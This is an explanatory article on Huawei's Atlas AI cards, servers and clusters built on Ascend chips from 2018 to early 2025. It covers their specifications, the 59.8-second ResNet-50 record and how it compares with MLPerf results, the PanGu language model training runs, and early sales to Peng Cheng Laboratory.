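# Huawei's Atlas AI cards, servers and clusters before CloudMatrix, 2018 to early 2025

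## What the Atlas machines were and how they were built, 2018 to 2019

Atlas is Huawei's brand of computing hardware for artificial intelligence. The range runs from a module half the size of a credit card to clusters that fill a machine room. Since October 2018 Huawei has built it around its own Ascend chips, which are accelerators specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Huawei calls them neural-network processing units, or NPUs. The largest early Atlas machine was the Atlas 900, a cluster unveiled in September 2019 with 1,024 chips working on a single task. Similar clusters were at the top of the range until April 2025, when CloudMatrix 384, a differently built system, replaced them.

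### Training, inference and peak speed

A neural network holds a large set of numbers, its parameters, which turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Training sets the parameters by running examples through the network, measuring the error, adjusting the parameters slightly and repeating this many thousands of times. Inference is running the trained network on new data. Huawei's course slides, *Atlas AI Computing Platform*, give the example of a surveillance system that recognises a captured face. Recognising one face takes far less arithmetic than training the network, so a chip drawing a few watts can do it inside a camera, while training occupies whole servers.

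Manufacturers rate accelerators in FLOPS, floating-point operations a second. A teraflops (TFLOPS) is a trillion of them and a petaflops (PFLOPS) a thousand trillion. The FLOPS ratings here are for 16-bit numbers (FP16), the usual format for training at the time. For inference, makers often quote operations on 8-bit integers (INT8), counted in TOPS, trillions of operations a second. All of these are peak ratings, calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can perform in a clock cycle and by the clock speed. No real program reaches the peak, because the units stand idle whenever data arrive late from memory. According to *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019), the slides for Huawei's talk at the Hot Chips conference, the arithmetic units of a 512-TOPS chip can take in 2,048 terabytes a second, while the chip's main memory supplies about one. To keep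 the units busy, the chip needs small, fast memories of its own and software that uses each number many times once it is there.

When one training job is spread over many chips, the links between the chips can limit the cluster's speed as much as the chips themselves do. In the most common arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and works on a different share of the examples. From its share it computes a gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. If each chip applied only its own gradient, the copies would drift apart. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), a report on training a Chinese language model with Ascend chips, explains that the chips therefore have to combine their gradients before every update. For a network of 25 million parameters, with two bytes for each, every chip has to send about 50 megabytes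 at every step.

### The range of October 2018

The Atlas name predates the chips. Huawei introduced Atlas in September 2017 as a "cloud hardware platform" that pooled processors, disks and accelerators and assigned them to customers on demand (Huawei, 2017). The accelerators came from Nvidia, the American company whose graphics processors (GPUs) dominated the field. *Huawei Launches Intelligent Cloud Platform using New Heterogeneous Servers* (Feldman, 2017) describes one server with up to eight Nvidia P100 or P40 cards and another with up to 16 smaller P4 cards.

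A year later Huawei replaced the foreign part. On 10 October 2018 it announced two chips that shared a design called Da Vinci, the small Ascend 310 and the large Ascend 910. According to Synced's *Huawei Leaps into AI; Announces Powerful Chips and ML Framework* (2018), the Ascend 310 delivered 8 TFLOPS in FP16 or 16 TOPS in INT8 while drawing 8 watts. The chip-analysis firm TechInsights reports that it has two Da Vinci cores running at 500 MHz, eight ordinary Arm processor cores and a video engine that can decode sixteen high-definition streams at once. The video engine suggests that the intended market was cameras.

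The next day Huawei (2018) relaunched Atlas, as "an evolution" of the 2017 platform, with four products:

- The Atlas 200 is a module for building into cameras and drones. It analyses 16 video channels on about 10 watts.
- The Atlas 300 is a short plug-in card for servers, rated at 64 TOPS in INT8.
- The Atlas 500 "edge station" is a box the size of a television set-top unit, for sites such as shops and roadsides where sending all the video to a data centre would be slow or costly.
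- The Atlas 800 "appliance" is a machine with the AI software already installed, which Huawei promised would be ready for work two hours after unpacking.

The card's 64 TOPS comes from four Ascend 310s. Huawei's 2020 data sheet for the whole range, *Atlas AI Computing Solution*, lists the equivalent card at 88 TOPS, with a maximum draw of 67 watts. The TOPS figure is higher because Huawei now rated the fastest setting of the same chip at 22 TOPS instead of 16. Ratings on Atlas data sheets changed like this more than once, and those for the training servers are more confusing.

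### The Ascend 910

None of the 2018 figures was for a training machine. Huawei did not add training machines to the range until it had the Ascend 910, which it launched on 23 August 2019 and called the "world's most powerful AI processor" (Huawei, 2019).

Most of the chip's arithmetic happens in what Huawei calls the cube unit. In one clock cycle, a cube unit multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices, which takes 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096, multiplications, each followed by an addition. Every Da Vinci core also has a vector unit, for operations that run along a list of numbers, and a scalar unit, which handles loops, branches and memory addresses. The Ascend 910 has 32 of these cores. At a clock speed of 1 GHz, their cube units can do about 262 trillion operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately. Huawei counts 8 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second) per core, which gives 256.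 The Tesla V100, Nvidia's best GPU when Huawei announced the chip, had a peak of 125 TFLOPS, according to Synced.

So on paper the chip was twice as fast as its main rival. Huawei's comparison of speed relative to silicon area needs more care. At Hot Chips, Liao and colleagues compared the chip's 256 TFLOPS from 182.4 square millimetres with the V100's 120 TFLOPS from 416 square millimetres. But the 182.4 figure covers only the 32 cores, at 5.7 square millimetres each. The die that contains them measures 456 square millimetres, and Huawei also benefited from a newer manufacturing process.

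In the finished package, the compute die carries the 32 cores, 16 Arm processor cores and video-decoding circuits. Next to it are four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which total 32 gigabytes and deliver about 1.2 terabytes a second. A separate 168-square-millimetre die called Nimbus handles most of the input and output. TechInsights thought Huawei had split it off to save money, since circuits that drive external links can be made with an older, cheaper process. Two blank pieces of silicon keep the package mechanically even, a detail that the hardware site ServeTheHome's *Huawei Ascend 910 Provides a NVIDIA AI Training Alternative* also notes.

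The power rating is less settled than the speed. Telecompaper's *Huawei launches Ascend 910 processor, MindSpore AI computing framework* (2019) reported that Huawei had planned for 350 watts and announced 310 at the launch. TechInsights reconciled the two figures by assigning 310 watts to the chip and 350 to the complete accelerator card. That is sensible, but Huawei's own figures were inconsistent. *DaVinci* (Xu, 2020), a later version of the company's slides, gives 300 watts on one page and "up to 350W" on another.

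### Cards, servers and a confusion of names

Huawei did not offer the Ascend 910 as a bare chip. In September 2019 it announced two products for customers who wanted less than a cluster, the Atlas 300 and the Atlas 800. The trade outlet Data Center Dynamics described the Atlas 300 as a training card with 256 TFLOPS and the Atlas 800 as a server with eight chips and 2 PFLOPS. Both names were already in use, so "Atlas 300" could mean a card for analysing video or a card for training models, and the two had different chips, sizes and power needs. The safest way to tell the products apart is by model number. In Huawei's 2020 data sheet, models with numbers beginning with 3 are for inference and those beginning with 9 are for training.

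| Name | Use | What is in it | Huawei's peak rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 300 card (2018) | Inference | Ascend 310 chips | 64 TOPS INT8 |
| Atlas 300I, models 3000 and 3010 | Inference | Ascend 310 chips | 88 TOPS INT8 |
| Atlas 300 training card (2019), later 300T, model 9000 | Training | One Ascend 910 | 256 or 280 TFLOPS FP16 |
| Atlas 800 appliance (2018) | General AI work | Server with AI software installed | None in the launch release |
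| Atlas 800, model 3000 | Inference | Up to eight 300I cards, two Kunpeng 920s | 704 TOPS INT8 |
| Atlas 800, model 3010 | Inference | Up to seven 300I cards, one or two Intel processors | 616 TOPS INT8 |
| Atlas 800, model 9000 | Training | Eight Ascend 910s, four Kunpeng 920s | 2 to 2.56 PFLOPS FP16 |
| Atlas 800, model 9010 | Training | Eight Ascend 910s, two Intel processors | 2 or 2.24 PFLOPS FP16 |

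The training server is 4U (about 18 centimetres) high and draws at most 5.6 kilowatts. Model 9000 uses four of Huawei's own Arm-based Kunpeng 920s as its general-purpose processors, which load the data and run the operating system. Model 9010 uses two Intel processors instead. The earlier server shown in the Hot Chips slides also used Intel processors, with two Xeons and a 6-kilowatt rating. ServeTheHome likened its layout to Nvidia's DGX-1 and was surprised that it didn't use the Kunpeng. According to TechInsights, the card and the server began shipping in the first quarter of 2020.

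Eight chips at 256 TFLOPS make 2.05 PFLOPS, which Huawei rounds to 2. Yet Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server*, a data sheet for model 9000, has "2.56 / 2.24 / 2 PFLOPS" in the row for computing power, and only the highest figure in the headline. The explanation is that "Ascend 910" was also a family name. The Georgetown University research centre CSET went through the documentation of more than 20 servers and found five models of the first-generation chip, with 30 to 32 working cores and a top rating of 320 TFLOPS. Eight of the 320-TFLOPS chips give 2.56 PFLOPS, and eight at 280 give 2.24. (Two of the five models have a "B" in their names, 910 B and 910 B Pro. They are not the Ascend 910B, Huawei's second-generation chip.)

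A customer reading the headline could easily think a server with 256-TFLOPS chips was 25% faster than it was. The power row does not help, because the maximum is 5.6 kilowatts on both the sheet that lists up to 2.24 PFLOPS and the one that lists up to 2.56. In a footnote on both sheets, Huawei describes this value as under "continuous optimization". Its claimed lead in energy efficiency over rival servers still grew from 1.16 times to 1.3 times between the two sheets, only because the listed computing performance had increased.

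### A gradient's path through the Atlas 900

The Atlas 900 consists of many of these eight-chip servers connected by a network, and most of what was new about it was in the network.

It starts on one chip, which has just finished its share of the examples. The nearest other chips are in the same server, connected by HCCS, Huawei's own high-speed link. Each Ascend 910 has three HCCS ports, each carrying 240 gigabits (30 gigabytes) a second. A chip can therefore reach three others directly, so four chips form a fully connected group, but in a server of eight some pairs have no direct HCCS link. The 50 megabytes from the earlier example would cross one port in under two milliseconds. PCIe 4.0, which is twice as fast as PCIe 3.0, connects the chips to the Kunpeng processors and brings in the training data.

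The combined gradient then has to leave the server. Each of the server's eight chips has its own 100-gigabit Ethernet port for this. The ports use RoCE, which lets one machine read and write another's memory directly over Ethernet, without passing the data through the general-purpose processors. Each port moves 12.5 gigabytes a second, less than half the speed of one HCCS port, so the same 50 megabytes now takes four milliseconds. Zeng and colleagues describe this pattern as typical of clusters, with bandwidth highest inside a server, lower between servers in a rack and lowest between racks. Software can reduce the delay by adding gradients together inside each server first, so that less data travels over the slow links. In the Atlas 900, Huawei's communication library does this, planning the exchange around the layout of the network.

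The ports connect to Huawei's CloudEngine switches. Yicai Global's *Huawei Unveils the World's Fastest AI Training Cluster Atlas 900* (2019) names the CloudEngine 8800, while Huawei's *Unveiling Technologies of Atlas 900* names the larger 16800. Both may be right, since clusters commonly have one layer of switches near the servers and another joining the racks. Huawei gives the network's capacity as 100 terabits a second and calls it "non-blocking", meaning that all the ports can send at full speed at once. The figure matches the ports' combined speed, since 128 servers with eight 100-gigabit ports each come to 102.4 terabits a second.

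Huawei's engineers put most of their effort into keeping this network from losing packets, the small units into which Ethernet divides data. When too many packets reach one switch at once, its buffers overflow and it discards some, which the senders then have to transmit again. This hardly matters for web pages, but in training the next step cannot begin until the last gradient has arrived, so one late packet can hold up a thousand chips. Huawei states that losing one packet in a thousand halves the network's throughput, and that the network breaks down at a loss of 2%. To prevent such losses, Huawei's iLossless algorithm predicts congestion from current traffic and adjusts the flow before the buffers fill.

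The reasoning is sound, but the numbers should be read with some caution. Huawei attributes the one-in-a-thousand figure to "test data" without describing the test. The same article says that a full ImageNet training run, the standard image-recognition exercise of the period, takes about 10 billion operations. A single Ascend 910 at peak speed would finish that in 40 millionths of a second, so the figure is evidently too low by several orders of magnitude. The one outside result Huawei cites, from the testing company Tolly Group, is a 30% gain in service performance over traditional Ethernet. That is useful, but it is a much smaller effect than a halving, and it concerns Huawei's data-centre network in general rather than the Atlas 900.

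What a buyer would want to know is how much speed survives all this traffic. The usual measure is scaling efficiency, which Huawei calls linearity:

scaling efficiency = speed of the cluster ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip)

Huawei said the Atlas 900 reaches over 80% of its theoretical speed, according to Yicai Global. At 80%, a cluster of 1,024 chips does the work of about 819 chips that lose no time to communication. Huawei compared this with a rule of thumb that clusters of 32 servers reach at most half their theoretical speed. As evidence, it offered a single training run of 59.8 seconds at the launch.

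### Cooling and size

Packing the chips closely shortens the cables and concentrates the heat. Huawei designed the Atlas 900's cabinets for 50 kilowatts, which Yicai Global contrasts with 8 kilowatts for air-cooled cabinets, and used liquid to carry away more than 95% of the heat. Huawei claimed that the machine room would take up 79% less space as a result, and that the ratio of the data centre's total electricity use to that of its computers, known as PUE, would be less than 1.1.

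The 2020 data sheet describes the building block, the Atlas 900 PoD. Each PoD is one rack with 64 Ascend 910s and 32 Kunpeng 920s, the contents of eight Atlas 800 servers. It draws up to 43 kilowatts, or about 670 watts per Ascend chip. That is more than double the chip's rating because the Kunpeng processors, memory and power conversion also use power. Sixteen racks hold 1,024 Ascend chips and can draw close to 700 kilowatts, not counting the switches between them.

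Huawei advertised the Atlas 900 in a range of sizes. The product page, *Atlas 900 Computing Cluster (model 9000)*, lists "256 to 1024 PFLOPS" from "thousands" of chips. At 256 TFLOPS a chip, that range implies roughly 1,000 to 4,000 chips. The actual configurations were powers of two, from 1,024 chips (262 PFLOPS) to 4,096 chips (1,049 PFLOPS). Earlier plans were smaller. In October 2018 Huawei promised an "Ascend Cluster" of 1,024 chips for the second quarter of 2019, and its Hot Chips slides of August 2019 gave an upper limit of 2,048 chips and 512 PFLOPS. At the September launch, the cluster running on Huawei's cloud service had 1,024 chips, the bottom of the advertised range.

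The 2020 data sheet uses two different chip ratings. It lists a single rack at "up to 20.48 PFLOPS", which is 64 chips at 320 TFLOPS each. It lists the 4,096-chip cluster at "up to 1 EFLOPS", or 1,000 PFLOPS, which is consistent with 256 TFLOPS per chip. At the advertised rack speed, the cluster's 64 racks would reach 1.31 EFLOPS.

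## The 59.8-second record and what later tests showed, 2019 to 2023

Huawei presented the Atlas 900 in September 2019 with a result from a standard speed test, training the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and ImageNet-1k is a public collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. According to Yicai Global, Huawei claimed that 1,024 Ascend 910s had trained ResNet-50 v1.5, a slightly modified version of the network, to 75.9% accuracy in 59.8 seconds. Accuracy here is the share of unfamiliar photographs that the network labels correctly on its first guess. Huawei compared its time with 70.2 and 76.8 seconds from two other, unnamed manufacturers.

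### Where the rival times came from

Both times match results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set accuracy. In its closed division, all entrants must use the same model and the same optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. The open division allows other models and optimisers. *Yet Another Accelerated SGD*, by Fujitsu's Yamazaki (2019), explains that the organisers raised the ResNet-50 accuracy target from 74.9% to 75.9% for the July 2019 round, v0.6. Huawei evidently aimed for 75.9% as well.

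MLPerf publishes its times in minutes. Google's 1.28 minutes is 76.8 seconds, and Fujitsu's 1.17 minutes is 70.2. The two companies' own figures are slightly higher. Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues (2019) give 76.9 seconds for Google in *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods*, and Yamazaki gives 70.4 for Fujitsu. So Huawei probably got its figures for Google and Fujitsu by multiplying the published minutes by 60.

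Huawei's run was not an MLPerf entry. The Register's *Congrats, Nvidia and Google* lists five companies with results in that round: Google, Nvidia, Intel, Fujitsu and Alibaba. Fujitsu's engineers had tuned six settings that the closed division fixes, so its result went in the open division, where it was the only one. In October 2019 Yamazaki added Huawei to a table of record times, with a question mark in the column for batch size, the number of images the whole cluster processes between parameter updates.

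The table below combines his figures with those in *Extremely Accelerated Deep Learning*, a Fujitsu conference poster by Tabuchi, Kasagi and colleagues. The peak speeds for the V100 clusters assume 125 TFLOPS per chip.

| Run (2019) | Chips | Peak, PFLOPS | Batch size | Time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, closed division | 1,536 V100 | 192 | 55,904 | 79.8 |
| Google, closed division | 1,024 TPU v3 | 107 | 32,768 | 76.8 |
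| Fujitsu, open division | 2,048 V100 | 256 | 86,016 | 70.2 |
| Google, outside the closed rules | 1,024 TPU v3 | 107 | 32,768 | 67.1 |
| Huawei, outside MLPerf | 1,024 Ascend 910 | 262 | Unknown | 59.8 |

Google's 67.1-second result appeared in the same month as Huawei's claim. Kumar and colleagues used the same 1,024 TPUs, Google's own accelerators, and the same batch size as the official entry, and changed only how the optimiser worked. The official entry needed almost 73 passes over the photographs to reach the target. A different formula for momentum, the part of each update carried over from earlier steps, cut this to 70.6 passes and 72.4 seconds. Tuning the strength of the momentum and related settings, which the closed division did not allow, cut it to 64 passes and 67.1 seconds. These changes closed more than half of Google's 17-second gap to Huawei. Huawei's optimiser settings are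 unknown, so some of its lead may also have come from its optimiser.

Huawei's account of earlier records also makes the advance look larger than it was. Its article on the cluster's technology lists times of 24 minutes in September 2017, 11 minutes that November and four minutes in August 2018, followed by the Atlas 900's time. It leaves out all results from the following year, including Google's 1.8 minutes and Sony's 2.0. The four-minute time, which Huawei credits to Tencent, was for an older and simpler network than ResNet-50, which took Tencent 6.6 minutes. Huawei improved on the best MLPerf time by 15%.

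### Why 2.4 times the peak speed gave 1.3 times the result

On paper, the Atlas cluster had about 262 PFLOPS, 2.4 times the 107 PFLOPS of Google's pod. But it was only 1.3 times as fast, taking 59.8 seconds to the pod's 76.8, and only 1.1 times as fast as Google's faster run.

Part of the reason is that the job has a fixed size. Google's batch of 32,768 images gave each of its 1,024 chips 32 images per step. A pass over ImageNet took about 39 steps and the whole run about 2,850, so each step lasted about 27 milliseconds. If Google had doubled the number of chips and kept the same batch, which engineers call strong scaling, each chip would have processed 16 images per step. That would have halved the arithmetic per chip, but the chips would still have had to combine a gradient of the same size at every step. Kumar and colleagues report that updating the parameters already took about 6% of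 each step, and this work does not shrink with the number of images either. Chips also run less efficiently on small batches.

The alternative is weak scaling, in which the batch grows with the number of chips. This keeps each chip busy and reduces the number of steps. But a network trained with very large batches tends to be less accurate, or to need more passes over the data to reach the same accuracy. Fujitsu reached the target with a batch of 86,016, which Yamazaki called a record. On a small job like ResNet-50, therefore, a cluster soon can't make use of additional peak speed.

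Fujitsu's run is a better comparison than Google's because its 2,048 V100s had almost the same combined peak performance as the Atlas cluster. Huawei's run took 15% less time with half as many chips. That is a real advantage if the runs were otherwise alike, since fewer chips have to exchange gradients.

The network was not the main reason the Atlas cluster ran so far below its peak speed. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *AIPerf* that training ResNet-50 on one image takes about 23 billion operations, so seventy passes through the training set take about 2 × 10¹⁸. The Atlas cluster finished in 59.8 seconds, a sustained speed of about 35 PFLOPS, or 13% of its peak. The same calculation gives Google's pod 28 PFLOPS, or 26% of its peak.

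Most of the Atlas cluster's shortfall from its rated speed occurs within each chip, before any data reach the network. MindSpore's *Benchmarks*, a page of test results for Huawei's AI programming framework, lists one Ascend 910 at 1,787 images a second, which is about 41 TFLOPS, or 16% of the chip's rating. Huawei's figure of "over 80 percent" for the cluster's linearity is consistent with this, because linearity, or scaling efficiency, compares the cluster with the measured speed of one chip, not its peak. The 80% figure was not exceptional, since Yamazaki reports 77% for Fujitsu's 2,048 GPUs in 512 servers, well above the 50% that Huawei described as the usual ceiling for clusters of only 32.

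### Is 59.8 seconds plausible?

The single-chip rate also allows a rough check of the record itself. At 80% efficiency, 1,024 chips that each process 1,787 images a second would together process

1,787 × 1,024 × 0.8 ≈ 1.46 million images a second.

That comes to 87.5 million images in 59.8 seconds, or 68 passes over the 1.28 million photographs. A later version of MindSpore's *Benchmarks* lists a higher rate, 2,115 images a second, which would give 81 passes. Google needed 64 to 73 passes. So the chips were fast enough, and there is no reason to think Huawei invented the result.

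The lower estimate is more useful because its rate of 1,787 images a second was measured with 32 images per chip, which on 1,024 chips gives exactly Google's batch of 32,768. MindSpore measured the higher rate of 2,115 with 256 images per chip, which would mean a batch of 262,144, three times that of Fujitsu's record. With the optimiser of Google's official entry, Huawei would have needed about 73 passes and an efficiency of 85%. That is plausible, since MindSpore lists 94% for 16 chips, but it leaves little time for other work, such as the regular accuracy tests during the run. With an optimiser like the one in Google's 64-pass run, 75% would have been enough. It isn't possible to tell from the arithmetic which optimiser Huawei used, and only the first would have been allowed in the closed division.

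### "Two times faster" and the MLPerf results of 2020

A month before the cluster's launch, Huawei claimed that a single Ascend 910 running MindSpore was "about two times faster" on ResNet-50 than other mainstream training cards running Google's TensorFlow. Huawei did not name the other cards, but Nvidia's V100 was the obvious candidate. The ratio also fits the two chips' peak ratings, which *Huawei launches 'world's most powerful' AI chip Ascend 910* (Gong, 2019) compared at the time.

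Measured speeds were much closer. TechInsights used the same figure of 1,787 images a second and found it 9% higher than a V100's. The choice of framework may explain some of the difference. Nvidia and Fujitsu both used MXNet for their fastest ResNet-50 runs, so a V100 running TensorFlow may not have reached its best speed.

Huawei did enter the next MLPerf round, v0.7, published in July 2020. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, counted 138 results from nine organisations. Huawei submitted six configurations, four of them in the open division, and ran only one of the eight tests, ResNet-50. ServeTheHome's *MLPerf 0.7 Training Results When Winners Only Apply* compares Huawei's closed-division result on 512 Ascend 910s with a Google Cloud result on V100s. Huawei's system had 64 times as many chips and was about 56 times as fast.

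Before adjusting for communication losses, this puts an Ascend 910 at 88% of a V100's speed (56 ÷ 64). ServeTheHome rightly warns against comparing the chips this way, because 512 chips lose far more time to communication than eight V100s. If Huawei's cluster ran at 80% efficiency and the V100s lost nothing, one Ascend chip was about 1.1 times as fast as a V100 (0.88 ÷ 0.8), which agrees well with TechInsights' 9%. The chip could have been twice as fast only if the cluster's efficiency was 44%, far below what Huawei claimed for a machine twice the size.

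Comparing clusters of similar size avoids the problem, and TechInsights found Huawei 32% ahead of the V100 in such a comparison. The evidence therefore supports a lead of roughly 10 to 30% on this one network, far short of double the V100's performance. That was still a respectable result for a first training chip, and ServeTheHome also took it as proof that the Ascend 910 existed in quantity.

By then 59.8 seconds was no longer the fastest time. Kumar (2020) reported in *Google breaks AI performance records in MLPerf with world's fastest training supercomputer* that Google had trained ResNet-50 in under 33 seconds. Google's full machine had 4,096 TPU v3 chips and a peak performance of over 430 PFLOPS.

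### Tests by a customer

The first large measurements from outside Huawei came from Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen that had bought a 4,096-chip Atlas machine. It was also Huawei's partner in the project, so it had an interest in the results, but it published its methods.

Ren and colleagues, from the laboratory, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought MLPerf was a poor test for such a machine because its jobs do not grow with the size of the computer. They argued that people who get a bigger computer mostly use it for bigger problems. Their own benchmark, AIPerf, makes the computer design neural networks. Each server starts from ResNet-50, adds layers to produce new variants, trains these on ImageNet and uses the results to choose the next ones. The benchmark calculates the number of operations from the structure of each network, and the score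 is the number completed per second.

On all 4,096 Ascend 910s, the score was 194.5 PFLOPS, or 19% of the rated peak. That is 47 TFLOPS per chip, close to the 49 implied by MindSpore's faster single-chip figure. A laboratory outside Huawei thus confirmed the company's published speed for real work.

Ren and colleagues also found that the speed grew almost in proportion to the number of chips. This is weaker evidence for the Atlas network than it seems, because every server trained its own variants on its own eight chips, so gradients did not have to leave the server. The result shows that thousands of chips could work at the same time, without showing whether they could work closely together.

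MLPerf v1.0, published in June 2021, was a better test of that. A team from Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University entered with 128, 256 and 1,024 Ascend 910s, the largest number matching Huawei's record run. The team trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, as well as ResNet-50, so Ascend chips were no longer confined to a single image test. Russell (2021), in *Latest MLPerf Results*, reprints the team's statement, which describes the configurations but gives no times. The leading times in that round were well below a minute. NVIDIA's *MLPerf v1.0 Training Benchmarks* lists 24 seconds for ResNet-50 and 19 for BERT; the company used up to 4,096 GPUs in the round. A year later Google trained ResNet-50 in 11.5 seconds on 4,096 of its newer chips, according to AIwire (2022).

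### Language models as a test of the hardware

By 2021 the jobs that mattered to buyers of large clusters were very different from training ResNet-50. Zeng and colleagues trained PanGu-α, a Chinese language model, on 2,048 Ascend 910s. The largest of its three sizes had 207 billion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as ResNet-50.

A model of this size does not fit on one chip. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 414 gigabytes, and an Ascend 910 has 32. Thirteen chips would be full before they had stored any gradients or intermediate results. Giving every chip its own copy of the model, as in the ImageNet runs, is therefore impossible. Zeng and colleagues combined five techniques instead:

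- Data parallelism gives different examples to different groups of chips, each group holding one copy of the model.
- Operator-level parallelism divides a single large matrix multiplication among several chips.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line.
- Optimiser parallelism spreads the optimiser's stored values and the work of updating parameters over many chips.
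- Rematerialisation deletes intermediate results and calculates them again when the training needs them, which costs arithmetic but saves memory.

Each technique loads the machine differently. Chips that share one matrix multiplication have to exchange data within every layer, many times per step, while pipeline stages only pass results to adjacent stages. The software has to match these patterns to the fast links inside a server and the slower ones between servers. An ImageNet run needs only the first of the five techniques, so even the best possible result would not have shown whether the Atlas machines could train a large language model.

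PanGu-α showed that they could, though it is less informative about how well. The team collected 1.1 terabytes of text, but a given model was not necessarily trained on all of it. Zeng and colleagues tested the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters on a wide range of language tasks, such as answering questions and drawing inferences. For the largest version, with 200 billion parameters, they mainly reported how well it predicted text, along with samples of its writing.

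Its successor, PanGu-Σ, is stronger evidence that Ascend clusters could sustain long training runs. Huawei's researchers reported in 2023 that they had trained it on 512 Ascend 910s for about 100 days, using 329 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 1.2 million chip-hours, compared with 17 for the 59.8-second run. A one-minute run doesn't test how a cluster copes with the chip failures, dropped links and software crashes that occur over 100 days, when an operator has to save the model's state regularly and restart from the last copy.

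The figures for PanGu-Σ work out at about 38,000 tokens a second for the cluster, or 74 per chip, including any interruptions. That speed is hard to judge because PanGu-Σ uses only a small part of its more than a trillion parameters for each token, and it started from parameters already trained for PanGu-α. A fair comparison would need the same model on another maker's chips.

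## How Huawei sold the first generation in China, 2019 to 2022

When Huawei launched the Atlas 900 in September 2019, its deputy chairman, Ken Hu, said the company would not sell processors directly. Customers would use them through Huawei's cloud service, and partner companies would receive them as components, with priority for "integrated solutions" (Huawei, 2019).

Buyers had to rent time on the Ascend 910 or buy it inside a card, a server or a cluster. The chip therefore had no price of its own, which made its cost hard to compare with that of an Nvidia GPU.

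Buyers also had to move their existing programs to Huawei's software. Neural networks consist of operators, basic calculations such as matrix multiplication, and each operator needs a version written for the chip that runs it. Huawei supplied drivers for TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most common frameworks, and TechInsights thought these made porting easy. But Huawei's spending suggests that a lot of work remained. Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会在即,探秘中国超火的人工智能平台“昇腾”的生态进展*, a promotional article from July 2021, reports that the company put 100 million yuan (about $15 million) into a programme with more than 140 university teams that aimed to produce over 1,000 operators and 700 network models.

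### The Atlas 900 as a cloud service

Huawei rented out the Atlas 900 from the day it launched, as Zhao reported in *Huawei Launches ‘World’s Fastest AI Training Cluster’* (2019). Renting suited teams that needed hundreds of chips for a week but did not need to keep sixteen liquid-cooled racks afterwards. Huawei offered universities and research institutes what it called "a great discount", but its release did not give the discount's size or the full price.

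Hu aimed the sales pitch at scientists. He described researchers who waited months for results and promised that with Atlas "all these complaints will disappear" (Verdict, 2019). He brought on stage Philip Diamond, director-general of the Square Kilometre Array, a radio observatory under construction in Australia and South Africa. The observatory's regional data centres would together need more than 600 PFLOPS, over twice the peak of the launch cluster, and the Shanghai centre was working with Huawei. Huawei also cited weather forecasting, self-driving cars and oil exploration as uses.

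TechInsights assumed that Huawei had built the Atlas 900 mainly for its own cloud. After US sanctions cut off Huawei's supply of Ascend chips, TechInsights wrote that the company could no longer deliver systems that used the Ascend 910, but that customers could still rent the chip. Renting doesn't require new chips, because the same machine can serve one customer after another.

### Servers under other names

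Customers who wanted their own machines could buy Atlas cards and servers from early 2020. Huawei also let other manufacturers build Atlas hardware into servers and sell them under their own brands. By July 2021, nine firms were doing so, according to Huanqiu: Enginetech, Yangtze Computing, H3C, Digital China, PowerLeader, Huakun Zhenyu, Huanghe, Talkweb and Beilian Guoxin.

This gave buyers a choice of suppliers for assembly and service, but all nine depended on Huawei for the accelerators. Competition among them could therefore lower only the part of a server's price that did not go to Huawei. The arrangement also gave Huawei nine more sales forces. The company counted more than 500 partners of other kinds, mostly useful for software, and named security, electricity, finance, manufacturing, transport and telecoms as its target industries.

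### Peng Cheng Laboratory

Huawei's most important early customer was Peng Cheng Laboratory, the Shenzhen research institute that later ran the AIPerf benchmark and trained PanGu-α on its Atlas machine. At the launch of the Atlas 900, the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, described a plan to build an "exascale" AI computer (at least 1,000 PFLOPS) with Huawei.

Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory (PCL) opened the first phase of Peng Cheng Cloud Brain II on 29 November 2019. Global Times' *Huawei and PCL jointly push AI one step further* (2019), which reads like a Huawei press release, gives its computing power as 100 PFLOPS. At 256 TFLOPS a chip, that is about 390 Ascend 910s, or 49 eight-chip servers.

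The larger system, Pengcheng Cloud Brain II, arrived at an industrial park in Shenzhen's Nanshan district on 15 September 2020. It took up 3,011 square metres and consisted of four Atlas 900 clusters, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020). Trial operation began in October. Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020) lists 4,096 AI processors and 2,048 general-purpose ones, exactly as many as 512 Atlas 800 (model 9000) servers contain. In November 2019 Huawei had promised 1,000 PFLOPS "next year", and it nominally met that deadline.

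The price is missing from this account. The announcements of 2019 and 2020 did not include it, or any explanation of how the laboratory had awarded the contract. Gao presented the partnership on the day Huawei launched the Atlas 900, so the laboratory had evidently chosen Huawei before the product was on general sale. The relationship looks more like joint development than an ordinary purchase, although a Huawei executive said the company was proud to see the Atlas 900 "selected" for the project.

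The design changes also fit this reading. Gao's *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* lists the move from Intel-type processors to Kunpengs among them. The engineers also raised the capacity of the links between clusters from half the rate at which each cluster's servers could produce data to the full rate. The upgrade required 48 more switches and 4,096 optical modules, and allowed all 512 servers to work as one machine.

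Gao cited two national reasons for building the computer: China's programme of open platforms for AI and the major scientific facilities in its five-year plan. Gao also wanted it to strengthen research in the region around Shenzhen and meet the city's demand for AI applications.

The laboratory used the machine mostly for large models, including PanGu-α and models for images, translation, graphs, and combinations of text and pictures. It also lent more than 80 PFLOPS, about 8% of the machine's total, to a programming competition with over 5,000 entrants.

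The laboratory was a customer, but some of the work there also gave Huawei ported models it needed to win other customers. Visiting programmers used the machine to adapt more than 70 models to Huawei's MindSpore framework in three organised rounds. By Gao's count, these made up over 60% of all the ported models in MindSpore's public collection.

### City computing centres

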